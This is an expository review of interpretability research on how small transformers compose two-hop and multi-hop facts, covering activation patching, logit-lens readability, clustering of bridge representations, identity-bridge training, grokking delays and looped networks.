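Ye and colleagues used their strict form of activation patching, called cross-query semantic patching, to find where the network represents the bridge entity. They copy the state at r1 after layer 5 from a donor question (e1, r1, r2) into the r6 position of another question, (e5, r6, r7). The test succeeds if the answer becomes r7(r1(e1)), the entity that r7 leads to from the donor's bridge. The test can be run only when the donor's bridge entity has the relation r7. Each entity has 20 of the 200 relations, so about one in ten random pairs of questions is suitable.

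The test worked best at r1 in the middle layers, so Ye and colleagues used the state at that position after layer 5 for the rest of their analysis. In phase I the test almost never succeeded at any layer or position. In phase II it worked when the donor's first hop was an ID fact, and in phase III it also worked when the first hop was an OOD fact.

The success with OOD facts is the most informative of these results. When the donor's first hop is an ID fact, the training set may contain the composition e1 r1 r7, so the upper layers could have memorized its answer. They could not have done so when the first hop is an OOD fact, because no training composition contains one. The upper layers must therefore be using something that the OOD route to the bridge shares with the ID routes.

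### When the bridge can be read but not used

When the logit lens can read the bridge entity from a hidden state, many researchers take this as evidence of two-step reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring how often they could read the correct bridge in each phase. In the direct method, they applied the logit lens to the state at r1 after layer 5. They also inserted that state into a random question at the same position, let the remaining layers process it, and then read the result. The table gives the success rates for both methods.

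| Method | Source of the bridge | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | ID fact | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Direct | OOD fact | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| After the remaining layers | ID fact | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After the remaining layers | OOD fact | 83.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

In phase I, the direct method already read the bridge from 92.1% of the states from ID facts, although the network still failed on nearly all Test-II questions. As in Wang and colleagues' network, learning the atomic facts was enough to make the bridge readable.

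Ye and colleagues also claim that in phase II the bridge was about equally readable whether it came from an ID or an OOD fact, even though the network could use only the ID ones. Their figures for the second method support this, at 99.9% for ID facts and 98.6% for OOD facts. The direct method gave 98.8% and 81.3%, and that gap closed only in phase III, when the network learned to answer Test-OI questions. Direct readability of OOD facts therefore improved along with performance. The claim that a bridge can be readable without being usable rests mainly on the ID facts in phase I.

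In another experiment the opposite happened, and the network used a bridge that it could not name. Ye and colleagues removed all ID atomic facts from training but kept the compositions and the OOD atomic facts. The OOD facts still taught the network to name an entity at the r1 position. If it represented all bridges the same way, it should also have been able to complete ID facts such as "e17 r5", which it had never seen alone. It completed some of them correctly early in training, but that accuracy soon fell while accuracy on Test-II kept rising.

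The network had therefore switched to a representation of the bridge that its upper layers could use but its final step could not turn into the entity's name. A probe trained to identify the bridge might still have been able to read it. A researcher relying on the logit lens could have concluded that the network was not composing facts, although it answered a growing share of unseen questions.

When Ye and colleagues removed only some of the ID atomic facts, the network kept a readable representation of the bridge entity. It learned to complete the missing facts at about the same time as it learned to answer Test-II questions. If (e17, r5, e402) is missing, the network can still learn from compositions beginning with e17 r5 that this pair leads to the same answers as other routes to e402. Some of those other routes also appear in training as atomic facts, which include the entity's name.

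### Measuring clusters with cosine similarity

Since readability did not explain when the network began to compose facts, Ye and colleagues looked at whether it represented the same bridge entity in the same way each time. They collected the states at r1 after layer 5 from questions that share a bridge entity and compared their directions using cosine similarity:

cos(s, c) = (s · c) / (‖s‖ ‖c‖)

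The result is 1 if two states point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For each bridge entity, Ye and colleagues averaged the states that came from ID facts to get a center, c, and then calculated two scores:

ID cohesion = average of cos(s, c) over the states s that came from ID facts

OOD alignment = average of cos(s, c) over the states s that came from OOD facts

They averaged each score over all bridge entities. In the standard dataset, about 19 ID facts and one OOD fact lead to each entity on average. For e402, ID cohesion measures how similar the states for routes such as e17 r5 are to one another, and OOD alignment measures how similar the state for e63 r8 is to them.

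ID cohesion rose steadily, along with accuracy on Test-II. OOD alignment began to rise later, along with accuracy on Test-OI. Ye and colleagues also plotted the states for one randomly chosen entity, which were scattered in phase I. In phase II the states from ID facts formed a tight cluster, and in phase III the states from OOD facts began to join it.

The absolute values of these scores are hard to interpret because the ID states are part of the center they are compared with. If 19 states were perpendicular to one another, each would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.23 with their average. The scores would also be high if the states for all entities pointed in roughly the same direction, which would not help the network tell the entities apart.

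Chang and colleagues avoid both problems by taking the average similarity between states that share a middle value and subtracting the average similarity between states that don't. In their network, the states clustered at the second input symbol, which corresponds to the r1 position, and the clusters were stronger when the training data contained more evidence that two inputs were interchangeable. Their study was separate and used a different task, so the clustering is probably not an artifact of the scores that Ye and colleagues chose.

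### Why OOD facts work as first hops

The training compositions push the network to represent all ID routes to e402 in the same way, but none of them contains the OOD route e63 r8, so it is not obvious why the states from OOD facts should join the clusters.

Ye and colleagues explain this in two steps. First, an atomic fact and a composition that begins with it share the state at r1, so the ID facts tie the representation used in compositions to the entity's name. Second, the OOD facts also train the network to produce the entity's name at this position, and with long training their states move into the cluster formed by the ID facts. The upper layers can then process the OOD states in the same way as the ID states.

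If this explanation is right, a network should fail Test-OI when nothing links the two representations. When Ye and colleagues trained a network on compositions and OOD atomic facts but no ID atomic facts, its accuracy on Test-OI stayed near chance. The same mix of training data had led the network to stop using readable representations. It learned one representation of e402 from the OOD facts and another from the compositions.

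The result also shows a limit of the storage explanation. The network had learned (e63, r8, e402) as an atomic fact and had used r9 as a second hop from e402 during training. According to the storage explanation, both facts should have been in the layers where they were needed, yet the network could not combine them. The lower layers must also deliver the bridge in the form that the upper layers have learned to use.

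Ye and colleagues then tested how large a majority of ID facts the network needs, using ID/OOD splits of 80/20, 50/50 and 30/70. All three networks learned to answer Test-II questions, but only the one with 80% ID facts later learned to answer Test-OI questions. In the other two, OOD alignment and Test-OI accuracy stayed low.

But the three networks differed in more than their share of ID facts. Ye and colleagues say they kept the total number of atomic facts and the ratio of compositions to ID facts constant, so the network with 30% ID facts must have had fewer than half as many training compositions as the one with 80%. The ratio also can't have been 7.2 in a world of the standard size, because with 30% ID facts each fact has only about six ID continuations. The experiment shows that phase III does not always follow phase II, but not how much of the difference between the networks was due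 to the share of ID facts.

Ye and colleagues call the success on Test-OI "illusory" because they think it is a side effect of the ID facts and not a general ability to use any stored fact as a first hop. The word seems too strong, because the network correctly answers questions whose first fact it has only seen alone, and it can't do so without using that fact. Their evidence shows that the ability is fragile, since it depends on the other facts in the training data.

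### Three hops and a larger network

Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with chains of three facts. They used 1,000 entities, 100 relations, 8,000 ID facts and 2,000 OOD facts. Training included 120,000 three-hop compositions of ID facts, about 23% of those possible. Each of the three facts in a test question can be ID or OOD, so there are eight kinds of question.

Apart from questions made entirely of ID facts, the network improved significantly only on those whose first fact was OOD and whose other two were ID. It failed whenever the second or third fact was OOD. OOD alignment for the first bridge entity closely followed accuracy on the questions where only the first fact was OOD. The problem with second hops therefore applies to every hop after the first.

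Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from Alibaba with 1.5 billion weights, on the standard dataset. It went through all three phases, but ID cohesion and Test-II accuracy no longer rose together, because the clusters formed early and accuracy improved only later. They conclude that clustering is necessary for composing facts but not sufficient, because the network must also learn the second hop. They argue that the small network learns both at the same time, which makes clustering look like the whole explanation.

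The paper cites the three-hop network as a second example of clusters forming before accuracy rises, but the larger model is a clearer example because the paper's descriptions of the three-hop network conflict. According to the main text, cohesion leveled off early while accuracy rose gradually, but according to the appendix, the two rose together.

### Whether clustering causes generalization

Two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. Clustering could even result from generalization. Once the upper layers have a single entry for the r9 of e402, training might push every route to e402 toward the state that triggers it.

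The results for Test-OI are harder to explain in this way. The second hop already works by the end of phase II, so only a usable bridge from the OOD fact is missing. No training composition contains the OOD fact, so the error on compositions can't draw its state into the cluster. In the larger model, accuracy on Test-OI fluctuated considerably during training, and OOD alignment rose and fell with it. This is better evidence of a link than two steadily rising curves would be, though a third factor could still be driving both.

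Zhang and colleagues tried to test the link with their own version of patching, which swaps in a state for the same bridge entity from a different atomic fact. They also replaced the state at the last position with one from a question with a different answer, so that no memorized answer would remain there. Early in training, the network could rarely recover the correct answer. Its success rate with states from ID facts then rose along with Test-II accuracy, and the rate with states from OOD facts rose later, along with Test-OI accuracy.

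They conclude that generalization comes from the gradual alignment of these states. But their test is almost the same as asking the network an ordinary two-hop question. If they insert the state for e63 r8 into a question that ends in r9, the upper layers receive almost the same information as they would from the question e63 r8 r9, which belongs to Test-OI. So we would expect the success rate to follow Test-OI accuracy whatever caused the improvement. The experiment confirms that the upper layers treat the states as interchangeable, but it doesn't show that they do so because the states point in similar directions.

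Chang and colleagues offer evidence from a different task, in which one input symbol affects the answer in more than one way. On this task, their networks failed to form a single representation for each middle value and generalized less well, but the task's structure may have affected clustering and generalization separately.

*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that a simplified model composes two facts perfectly when training aligns the bridge entity as the output of the first hop with the same entity as the input to the second. Without this alignment, the model learns both facts but cannot combine them. Ye and colleagues measured the agreement between different routes to the same entity, not between its two roles, so the proof does not directly cover their scores.

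A more direct test would change only the direction of a state. A researcher could take a network at the end of phase II, when it can answer e17 r5 r9 but not e63 r8 r9, and rotate the state for e63 r8 toward the center of the e402 cluster in small steps. If the network lacks only clustering, it should begin to answer e63 r8 r9 correctly without further training. If it still fails when the state points in the same direction as the center, the upper layers depend on something that cosine scores don't measure, such as the length of the state.

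## 2025: the identity bridge and answers reached without two steps

All the routes to e402 can produce similar states without those states resembling the network's representation of e402 when it appears in the input. In the standard task, e402 is the correct output for e17 r5 and the first token of e402 r9, and no training example requires a network to represent it the same way in both roles. In their standard network, Zhang and colleagues compared the state that holds the bridge entity, at r1 after layer 5, with the state at the entity's own token after layer 1. The cosine similarity was −0.003, so the two states were nearly perpendicular.

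Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Identity Bridge*, added training examples that link the two roles. In each one, a bridge entity is both the whole input and the correct output, so the network is given "Michelle" and has to predict "Michelle". They call this zero-hop task an identity bridge. (Ma, Huang and colleagues, in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, use the same name for a method that addresses a different failure, in which a model that has learned "Alice's husband is Bob" cannot deduce that Bob's wife is Alice.) With the new examples, networks that had failed completely on OOD two-hop questions began to answer them, even though the examples contain no facts about the world.

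### A simpler world

Lin and colleagues' dataset differs from the standard one in ways that matter for interpreting this success. In the standard dataset, any entity can be a head, a bridge or a tail. Here the subjects, bridges and answers are separate sets of entities, and the two hops use separate relations. Each bridge has one route leading to it and one fact leading from it, compared with about 20 of each in the standard dataset.

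The training data contain every individual fact but no two-hop questions. Lin and colleagues count a question as OOD if its bridge never occurs in a two-hop training example, so every test question is OOD. The closest counterpart in the standard dataset is Test-OO, on which ordinary networks score zero.

They vary the difficulty by changing what they call complexity, C, the largest number of different answers that can follow from one subject. Their main datasets have a single second-hop relation, so C is also the number of first-hop relations. With N subjects, there are C × N bridges and C × N each of first-hop facts, second-hop facts and identity examples, so identity examples make up a third of the training data.

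When C = 1, each subject has one bridge and one answer. In this setting, standard GPT-2-style networks answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly if their training included the identity examples.

This seems to contradict the storage explanation, because without two-hop training questions, training doesn't reward storing a second copy of a fact in the upper layers. But Lin and colleagues also trained a one-layer network, which cannot perform one lookup after another, and it did equally well at C = 1, so there must be a way to get the right answer without a second lookup.

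### A network that only adds rows

The one-layer network, which Lin and colleagues call Emb-MLP, gives equal attention to every token in the input. Its output is therefore a plain sum:

scores for "Barack, wife, born in" = W[Barack] + W[wife] + W[born in]

Here W is a table with one row for each input token and one column for each possible output. Each row, such as W[Barack], lists how much its token adds to the score of each output. The order of the tokens has no effect.

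The network does not store W directly. It stores two matrices, E and P, and W is their product. Long training with the usual loss tends toward the smallest weights that still give every correct answer a fixed lead over its rivals. For a given W, the smallest possible value of ½(‖E‖² + ‖P‖²) is the nuclear norm of W, which is the sum of its singular values:

‖W‖* = σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …

A matrix has a low nuclear norm when its rows are multiples or mixtures of a few patterns. Training thus favors tables in which different tokens share patterns, even if this puts extra numbers into the table.

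Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, had traced another kind of inference to this preference. They trained a one-layer network on facts such as where people live and what language they speak, and it could infer a new person's language from where they lived. A version that stored the product of two weight matrices as a single matrix could not, which suggests that the split matters.

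### An example with two subjects

Suppose Barack's wife is Michelle, born in 1964, and Tom's wife is Eve, born in 1970. The table below is a possible W for this world, with numbers chosen here for illustration. The entry x, which links each husband to his wife's birth year, does not have a value yet.

| Input token | Michelle | Eve | 1964 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | 1 | 0 | x | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 1 | 0 | x |
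| Michelle | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Eve | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| wife | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| born in | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

With this table, the correct answer to every training example scores at least 1 more than any other answer, whether x is 0 or 0.5. For "Barack, wife", Michelle scores 1.5 and nothing else scores more than 0.5. For "Michelle, born in", 1964 scores 2 and the next-highest answers score 1. For the identity example "Michelle", Michelle scores 2 and 1964 scores 1.

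No training example asks for the birth year of Barack's wife, so the data leave x undetermined and the nuclear norm decides:

- With x = 0, the nuclear norm is about 7.43. The scores for "Barack, wife, born in" are 0.5 for Michelle, 0.5 for 1964 and 0.5 for 1970, so the network has no preferred answer.
- With x = 0.5, the nuclear norm falls to about 7.18, although the table now contains more nonzero numbers. The score for 1964 rises to 1, and the network gives the right answer.

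If the rest of the table stays the same, the value 0.5 requires the least total weight because it makes Barack's row exactly half of Michelle's. Barack needs a link to Michelle in any case, and Michelle's row already combines links to herself and to 1964. Copying that whole pattern at half strength takes less weight than creating a new one that contains only Michelle.

Without the identity examples, the table no longer has to link Michelle to herself. Her row needs only a single 1 under 1964, and Barack's needs only a single 1 under Michelle. The two rows then have no nonzero column in common, so any positive x increases the table's penalty. The rows for "wife" and "born in" can also shrink to zeros, and the network then outputs Michelle for "Barack, wife, born in".

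### What the two theorems prove

Lin and colleagues prove both outcomes for C = 1. Theorem 1 shows that when training includes identity examples for all the bridges, the correct answer to every two-hop question outscores every other token in the table with the lowest nuclear norm, although the network never trained on a two-hop question. Theorem 2 shows that without these examples the correct answer always loses, and the proof shows that it loses to the bridge, as in the toy example. Fine-tuned language models often make this mistake too. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), between 25% and 56% of the wrong answers to certain two-hop questions were the bridge.

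The theorems describe the optimal table, which training is not guaranteed to reach. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the close resemblance between the tables their networks learned and the theoretical ones. Also, one step in their proof of Theorem 1 holds only when there are enough subjects.

*Feature Resemblance* makes the general conclusion more credible. Its proof that a network must align the two roles of the bridge covers a model that learns its attention weights instead of spreading attention evenly, and in that model too, only the identity examples produce the alignment. In the paper's experiments, a GPT-2-style network answered 99.7% of the test questions correctly when trained with the identity examples and none when trained without them.

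Lin and colleagues found that single facts and identity examples were not enough for the one-layer network to connect a with d in chains of three facts, from a to b to c to d. The network made the connection after they added two-hop questions to the training data, even without identity examples, presumably because those questions already linked a to c and b to d.

### When a subject has several possible answers

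A link between subject and answer is enough only when each subject has one answer. Suppose C = 3 and, depending on the first relation, the answers are 10, 11 and 12 for subject 10, and 40, 41 and 42 for subject 40. The second of the three relations should select answer 11 for subject 10 and answer 41 for subject 40. In the one-layer network, the relation's row adds the same numbers for every subject, so it cannot make both selections. The network can narrow the answer down to three candidates but can only guess among them, so it is right about one time in C.

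Lin and colleagues tested values of C from 1 to 9 in networks modeled on GPT-2, LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma. Accuracy was near-perfect at C = 1 and fell steadily as C increased. The decline was similar in the standard GPT-2-style network and the one-layer network, which they take as evidence that both use the same mechanism. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since two different mechanisms could also produce similar accuracy.

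Two changes to training reduced the decline. One was to start with smaller weights. A standard GPT-2 draws its initial weights at random with a standard deviation of 0.02. Lin and colleagues set it to

σ = d^(−γ), with γ > 0.5

where d is the input size of the weight matrix. For example, a matrix with 768 inputs and γ = 0.8 would start at about 0.005. Stronger weight decay was the other change. Both put more pressure on the network to share patterns, and both restored much of the lost accuracy. With small initial weights, accuracy exceeded 1/C, so these networks must have been using the first relation to choose among a subject's answers.

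How they did so is less clear. Lin and colleagues argue that the state for a subject and its first relation moves closer to the state for the bridge, so the network can apply the facts it has learned about the bridge. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map of hidden states, which can distort distances and covers only six samples per setting.

Their observations of one network during training are more informative. At C = 2, the link from subject to answer appeared before two-hop accuracy rose. As accuracy rose, the states for the routes and the bridges converged. This suggests that the network first learned the direct link, which alone would give about 50% accuracy, and later made more use of the bridge.

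### Two lookups or one association

High accuracy on OOD two-hop questions therefore does not show that a network found the bridge and then looked up a fact about it. In the toy example, Barack's row contains the answer before the network processes "wife" or "born in". The row for "born in" only makes the network output a year instead of a person.

The test in *Feature Resemblance* shows this especially clearly, because its two-hop questions leave out the first relation. The network learns the equivalent of "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and is then asked when Barack was born. The expected answer is 1964, although Barack Obama was born in 1961. This causes no conflict in the artificial world, where subjects have no birth years of their own. In the standard world, e17 may well have its own r9 fact, and a network that answered e17 r9 with the r9 of e402 would get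 that fact wrong.

Huang and colleagues found that the same kind of association can produce false statements. They fine-tuned five language models on invented pairings, such as between where a person lives and which programming language they use, and the models tended to extend the pairings to new people. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* also describes shortcuts in arithmetic, where GPT-2-style networks solved multi-step problems without writing out the steps, but only after training on problems with a fixed pattern. Lin and colleagues report signs of direct associations in fine-tuned language models.

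Three kinds of evidence show that the two-stage circuit Wang and colleagues described in 2024 is not an association, at least for questions whose second hop is an ID fact.

In the standard world, the head entity and the second relation usually do not determine the answer. For example, the entity e17 leads to 20 bridges, and each has a one in ten chance of having an r9 fact. A valid question that begins with e17 and ends with r9 therefore has, on average, about two others that differ from it only in the first relation, and these normally have different answers. By this calculation, a network that ignored the first relation could answer at most about 44% of the questions correctly, even if it knew every possible answer. The networks came close to 100% on Test-II.

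Accuracy collapsed when Zhang and colleagues blocked the r2 position from reading from r1 in the upper layers. The r2 position would not need to read from r1 if it collected the answer directly from the head entity.

When Ye and colleagues moved a bridge state into a question with a different second relation, the model answered according to the new relation. Late in training, this also held for out-of-distribution first hops. If the state simply contained an answer, changing the second relation would not change the answer.

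The last two tests used networks that had the same basic design as the 2024 network and that other groups had trained on the same kind of data. The original experiments by Wang and colleagues are weaker evidence on this point because they counted any change of answer.

Researchers cannot run the most important of these tests on the identity-bridge networks in the world that Lin and colleagues built for their complexity sweep, because every two-hop question there ends in the same relation and each bridge has only one possible answer. If a researcher inserted the state for Eve and the output changed to 1970, the network might have looked up Eve's birth year, or the state might already have contained it. A world with several second-hop relations per bridge would distinguish these explanations, because the same inserted state would have to produce different answers for different relations. Such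 a world is also a harder test of the method, and in 2026 identity examples failed to produce composition in a denser task.

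## 2026: whether prolonged training creates the circuit

At φ = 7.2, the standard network needed about 50 times as many training steps to grok the composition of ID facts as it needed to fit its training data. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked what the extra steps achieve. They compared networks trained for all of those steps with networks that learned to compose sooner because their training data contained more compositions. Then they taught both kinds new facts.

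All of the networks share weights across layers, so they can learn to compose out-of-distribution facts. This design comes from Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's 2025 work on small recursive networks.

He and colleagues also use "grokking" differently. They mean late success on Test-OO, where neither fact is ID, whereas Wang and colleagues meant late success on Test-II, where both are. He and colleagues used the standard world with φ = 18, a ratio at which even the standard network learned Test-II with almost no delay. The new networks probably did too, so the experiments are about how networks learn, much later, to compose OOD facts. They are weak evidence about how the circuit forms when compositions of ID facts are scarce.

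### Finding the bridge before using it

To follow the computation, He and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer while the network worked on OOD questions. They counted the bridge as found if a decoded state matched the correct entity. Without any extra data, training went through three stages:

1. The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps.
2. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to find the correct bridge consistently on OOD questions.
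3. It then learned to use the bridge to produce the answer. Accuracy leveled off only after 1 million steps.

The third stage was the longest. For roughly 700,000 steps, the network could retrieve Michelle for questions about Barack's wife but could not reliably go on to retrieve 1964. In this run, the bridge became readable long before the second hop worked, as in the standard networks that Wang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues trained.

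### Training on the OOD facts in both roles

He and colleagues then added compositions containing OOD facts to the training data. For example, the Test-OO question e63 r8 r31 goes from e63 to e402 and then to e77. They never added this question itself, but they did add questions that combine one of its two OOD facts with an ID fact. The table shows how each kind of addition affects the test question, using the ID facts (e17, r5, e402) and (e402, r9, e1204) from the standard example.

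| Training data | Example of an added composition | What e63 r8 r31 now amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | none | Test-OO |
| OOD facts as first hops | e63 r8 r9 → e1204 | Test-IO |
| OOD facts as second hops | e17 r5 r31 → e77 | Test-OI |
| Both | both of the above | Test-II |

With both additions, the network got there within 300,000 steps instead of more than a million. Whenever it answered an OOD question correctly, the logit lens also showed the right bridge in the middle layers. He and colleagues conclude that the two networks reach the same solution. They argue that the network forms a route for ID facts early in training, and that the long training afterward only brings the sparsely trained OOD facts into it.

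Compositions are added only for OOD facts that occur in the test questions. In the standard world, this adds at most about 48,000 compositions, or 7% more training examples. The change in speed therefore comes almost entirely from which questions the network trains on, rather than how many.

However, the additions turn the "OOD" facts in the test questions into ID facts, so the network faces an ordinary Test-II question and unsurprisingly learned to answer it sooner. The experiment compares the internal routes of two networks trained on different data. It does not show that a network can skip the wait when OOD facts appear only on their own in training, and the network trained on such data had to wait.

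### How much the two routes have in common

The claim that the routes are identical rests on the logit lens, which detected the bridge in both networks when the answer was right. But two networks could share this property and still differ in how their upper layers turn the bridge into an answer. The lens also cannot show whether the answer depends on the bridge, as Ye and colleagues had found in a network that was still memorizing.

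Zhang and Chen have since produced a more extreme case, also in a network with shared weights. Their network uses a separate slot to carry the bridge from its first pass through the layers to its second. In one variant, they filled the slot with a hidden state instead of the bridge's token embedding, the list of numbers that represents that entity in the network's input. This variant would have looked almost perfect under the "bridge found" criterion, because the hidden state still predicted the correct bridge for at least 99.9% of OOD questions. But the network answered no more than 3% of those questions correctly.

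He and colleagues use a somewhat stronger criterion, because they look at the bridge and the answer together. A causal test, such as the strict activation patching that Ye and colleagues used on standard networks, would still be more convincing. If the network trained for longer and the network given extra data both passed such a test at the same layers, the case for a common route would be much stronger.

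Their explanation of the delay is still plausible. In the standard network that Ye and colleagues trained, OOD facts also joined an existing route late, but only as first hops.

### Fake grokking

In a further run, He and colleagues added only the compositions that use OOD facts as second hops. Accuracy on OOD questions again rose long after the network had fitted its training data, so the curve looked like grokking. But the correct answers did not come with a correctly recovered bridge in the middle layers. He and colleagues call such a network "fake grokked".

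This experiment and the previous one show that a network can form the circuit without a long delay if the data are rich enough, and that it can show the delay without forming the circuit, at least as far as the logit lens can detect. Earlier work had treated the circuit and the delay as one phenomenon, but these results show that an accuracy curve alone can't establish what a network has learned.

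It is less clear what the fake-grokked network does instead. It probably isn't ignoring the first relation, because that would limit its accuracy to about 44% in the standard world. He and colleagues say it performs comparably to the other networks on the original OOD facts. To answer e63 r8 r31, it has to treat e63 r8 like the other routes to e402 that it has seen followed by r31.

The network may still represent the bridge, but in a form that the logit lens cannot turn into a name, as happened when Ye and colleagues removed the ID atomic facts from training. If so, "fake" is too harsh, since the network would be composing facts through a bridge that the lens cannot read.

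One complication is that the fake-grokked network was trained on the atomic fact (e63, r8, e402), so it must be able to output e402. If its attention is one-way, as in GPT-2, the state at r8 is the same whether or not r31 follows. The last layer then has to turn that state into e402, which would make the bridge readable there, but too late for the second hop to use it. He and colleagues do not explore this or specify which token position they read.

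### Teaching a trained network new facts

The best evidence that the fake-grokked network really is different comes from the last experiment. A network that has learned the rule of composition, and not just a particular set of compositions, ought to apply the rule to facts it learns later. To test this, He and colleagues fine-tuned their trained networks on a dataset with three parts:

- 2,000 new facts, each of which gives an entity a relation that it did not have before;
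- 8,000 of the original ID facts, to keep the network from forgetting them;
- every composition that can be built from those 8,000 old facts.

No training composition contains a new fact, just as none contained an OOD fact in the original training. Suppose the network learns the new facts (e17, r44, e402) and (e402, r60, e88). The question e17 r44 r9 uses a new fact for the first hop and an old one for the second, and e17 r5 r60 does the reverse.

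On questions of the first kind, the naturally grokked network often found the bridge and then completed the second hop without another wait. On questions of the second kind, it found e402 but could not get from there to e88. The network trained with OOD facts in both roles gave the same results, so the wait gave no advantage here. The fake-grokked network memorized the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones, even when the new fact came first.

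The failure on second hops is more revealing, because the naturally grokked network had eventually learned to use OOD facts as second hops in the original training. If it had learned to treat a retrieved e402 exactly as it treats the token e402, it should have been able to use any new fact learned from the token as a second hop immediately, but it could not. Prolonged training had apparently made particular facts usable as second hops without giving the network a general way to use whatever it stores.

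That conclusion needs some caution because the fine-tuning was short and used little data. The published curves end at 40,000 steps, whereas the original run took more than a million. If the researchers picked the 8,000 old facts at random, each entity kept about four of them, which allows about four compositions per old fact, compared with 18 in the original training. He and colleagues expect the new facts to need either another grokking phase or much more fine-tuning data. The experiment shows that transfer to the second hop is not immediate, but it leaves open whether the delay would be shorter than in the original training.

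They also call the benefit of the circuit limited, which seems to understate the first-hop result. In the original training, the network took about 300,000 steps to find the bridge consistently on OOD questions. After that training, it could use newly learned facts as first hops within a much shorter run.

Large pretrained models show the opposite pattern. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models answered about 30% of two-hop questions correctly when the changed fact came first, but 81% to 89% when it came last.

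The two results may be compatible. In the second case, the answer is the text that the fine-tuning trained the model to produce. The models also learned one edited case at a time, and afterward they got right only 26% to 42% of the related facts about other subjects that they had known before. This suggests that they produced the new text even where it did not belong, which would raise the last-hop score without any second lookup. A network that learns 2,000 new facts together can't score well this way. The first-hop results differ too, perhaps because an edited fact has to displace an old one, while the new facts in the synthetic world don't contradict anything.

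### When to wait

He and colleagues present the choice as a trade-off between data and computation. If compositions are scarce, the network may need to be trained until it groks. If there are enough, training can stop once the network has fitted its data, and the result will be equivalent.

The second half of this advice is hard to follow outside a synthetic world. It requires compositions that use each fact in both roles, and the facts that appear only alone cause the trouble. A generator can write the missing questions in seconds because it has the complete list of facts. Ordinary text has no such list, and anyone who could write a composition for every isolated fact would already have the answers the network is supposed to derive.

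Longer training can also lower accuracy on OOD questions. Zhang and Chen trained one of their looped networks to predict every token, as language models do, and its OOD accuracy reached an average peak of 78% over six runs but fell to an average of 49% by the end of training. The network could still recall every individual fact, and in nearly all runs it still found the bridge for at least 86% of OOD questions, so longer training had damaged only the second hop. The same network kept its accuracy when it was trained to predict only the answers, so the decline may not apply to the networks that He and colleagues trained.

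He and colleagues note two limits of their work. Runs of more than a million steps took too much computation for them to search systematically through ways of adding data, so they do not know which additions produce fake grokking and which produce the circuit. They also restrict their conclusions to networks with shared weights because, they say, standard transformers appear unable to compose OOD facts even with extensive training. Venuto and Venuto later got a standard transformer to do so by changing only the form in which they presented single facts, so the same comparison is now possible without shared weights, though nobody appears to have run it yet.

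## 2024 to 2026: layers with shared weights

Weight sharing could let a transformer use (e402, r31, e77) as a second hop even if it has learned the fact only on its own. In a looped network of eight layers, layers 5 to 8 reuse the weights of layers 1 to 4. On the question e17 r5 r31, whose second fact is OOD, the two passes should go like this:

1. In the first pass, the network looks up e17 r5 and leaves a state for e402 at the r5 position. The state at the last position still represents r31.
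2. In the second pass, the last position reads e402 from the r5 position. The weights now running are the ones that complete the atomic fact "e402 r31", so they retrieve e77.

The second lookup can still fail even though the weights contain the fact. When the network learned the atomic fact, layer 1 received the embeddings of e402 and r31. In the second pass, layer 5 receives the output of the first pass, which may differ too much from the embedding of e402 for the lookup to work. Weight sharing does not guarantee that the two match, and much of the later research is about how to make them match.

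### First tests in the standard world

In 2024 Wang and colleagues modeled their looped network on the Universal Transformer, a 2019 design that repeats its layers, and trained it at φ = 12.6. They plotted the slow rise in OOD accuracy but did not analyze the hidden states, so the cause of the delay remained unexplained.

Kohli and colleagues returned to the question in April 2026, using the standard world at φ = 7.2 and a block of four layers that they ran one, two, four or eight times. Their OOD questions combined two OOD facts, as in Test-OO. With one pass, which makes the network an ordinary four-layer transformer, it failed completely on these questions. It took about 7,000 epochs to converge on them with two passes and about 2,000 with four. Each epoch takes roughly twice as much computation with four passes as with two, but the four-pass network still used less computation in total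 and converged in fewer hours.

The looped networks first fitted the training data, within about a hundred epochs, then generalized to ID questions, and learned OOD questions only after ID accuracy was nearly perfect.

Kohli and colleagues compared the two-pass network with an ordinary eight-layer one that does the same amount of computation. In the ordinary network, the bridge became readable by layer 5 for ID questions but only from layer 7 for OOD questions, which they consider too late for a second lookup. This doesn't agree well with earlier work, in which Wang and colleagues found the OOD bridge after layer 5 and Ye and colleagues could usually read it there too. Ye and colleagues also observed success on Test-OI, which would be impossible if the bridge always arrived late. The late arrival may therefore be particular to this network, while the missing second lookup is common to all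 three studies.

### Chains longer than those in training

A researcher can also run a repeated block more times at test time than in training, which might let the network follow longer chains. Kohli and colleagues tested this in a small world of 200 entities and 10 relations. They used 15,000 training questions for each chain length and introduced the lengths one at a time.

At first, networks trained on chains of up to 40 hops seemed to answer 80-hop questions. But patching hidden states in a 60-hop example showed that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations. In a random world, many entities lead to the same object through the same relation, so different routes merge as chains grow. The last relations then nearly determine where a chain ends, wherever it starts.

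In a rebuilt version of the world, each relation connects every entity to a different object. Two chains that start at different entities and follow the same relations therefore never meet, so the network has to use the whole question. A network trained with six passes learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one trained with eight passes learned up to 16. That is about two hops per pass, so one pass per hop is a simplification.

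None of these networks did well on chains longer than those in training when run with the same number of passes. With extra passes at test time, the six-pass network reached 17 hops and the eight-pass network 24. Part of this difference arose because the eight-pass network had been trained on longer chains. When Kohli and colleagues limited training to 12 hops for all the networks, the six-pass network reached 14 hops and the eight-pass network 19. Extra passes helped only networks trained with more than four passes. Ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers did not extend to longer chains at all.

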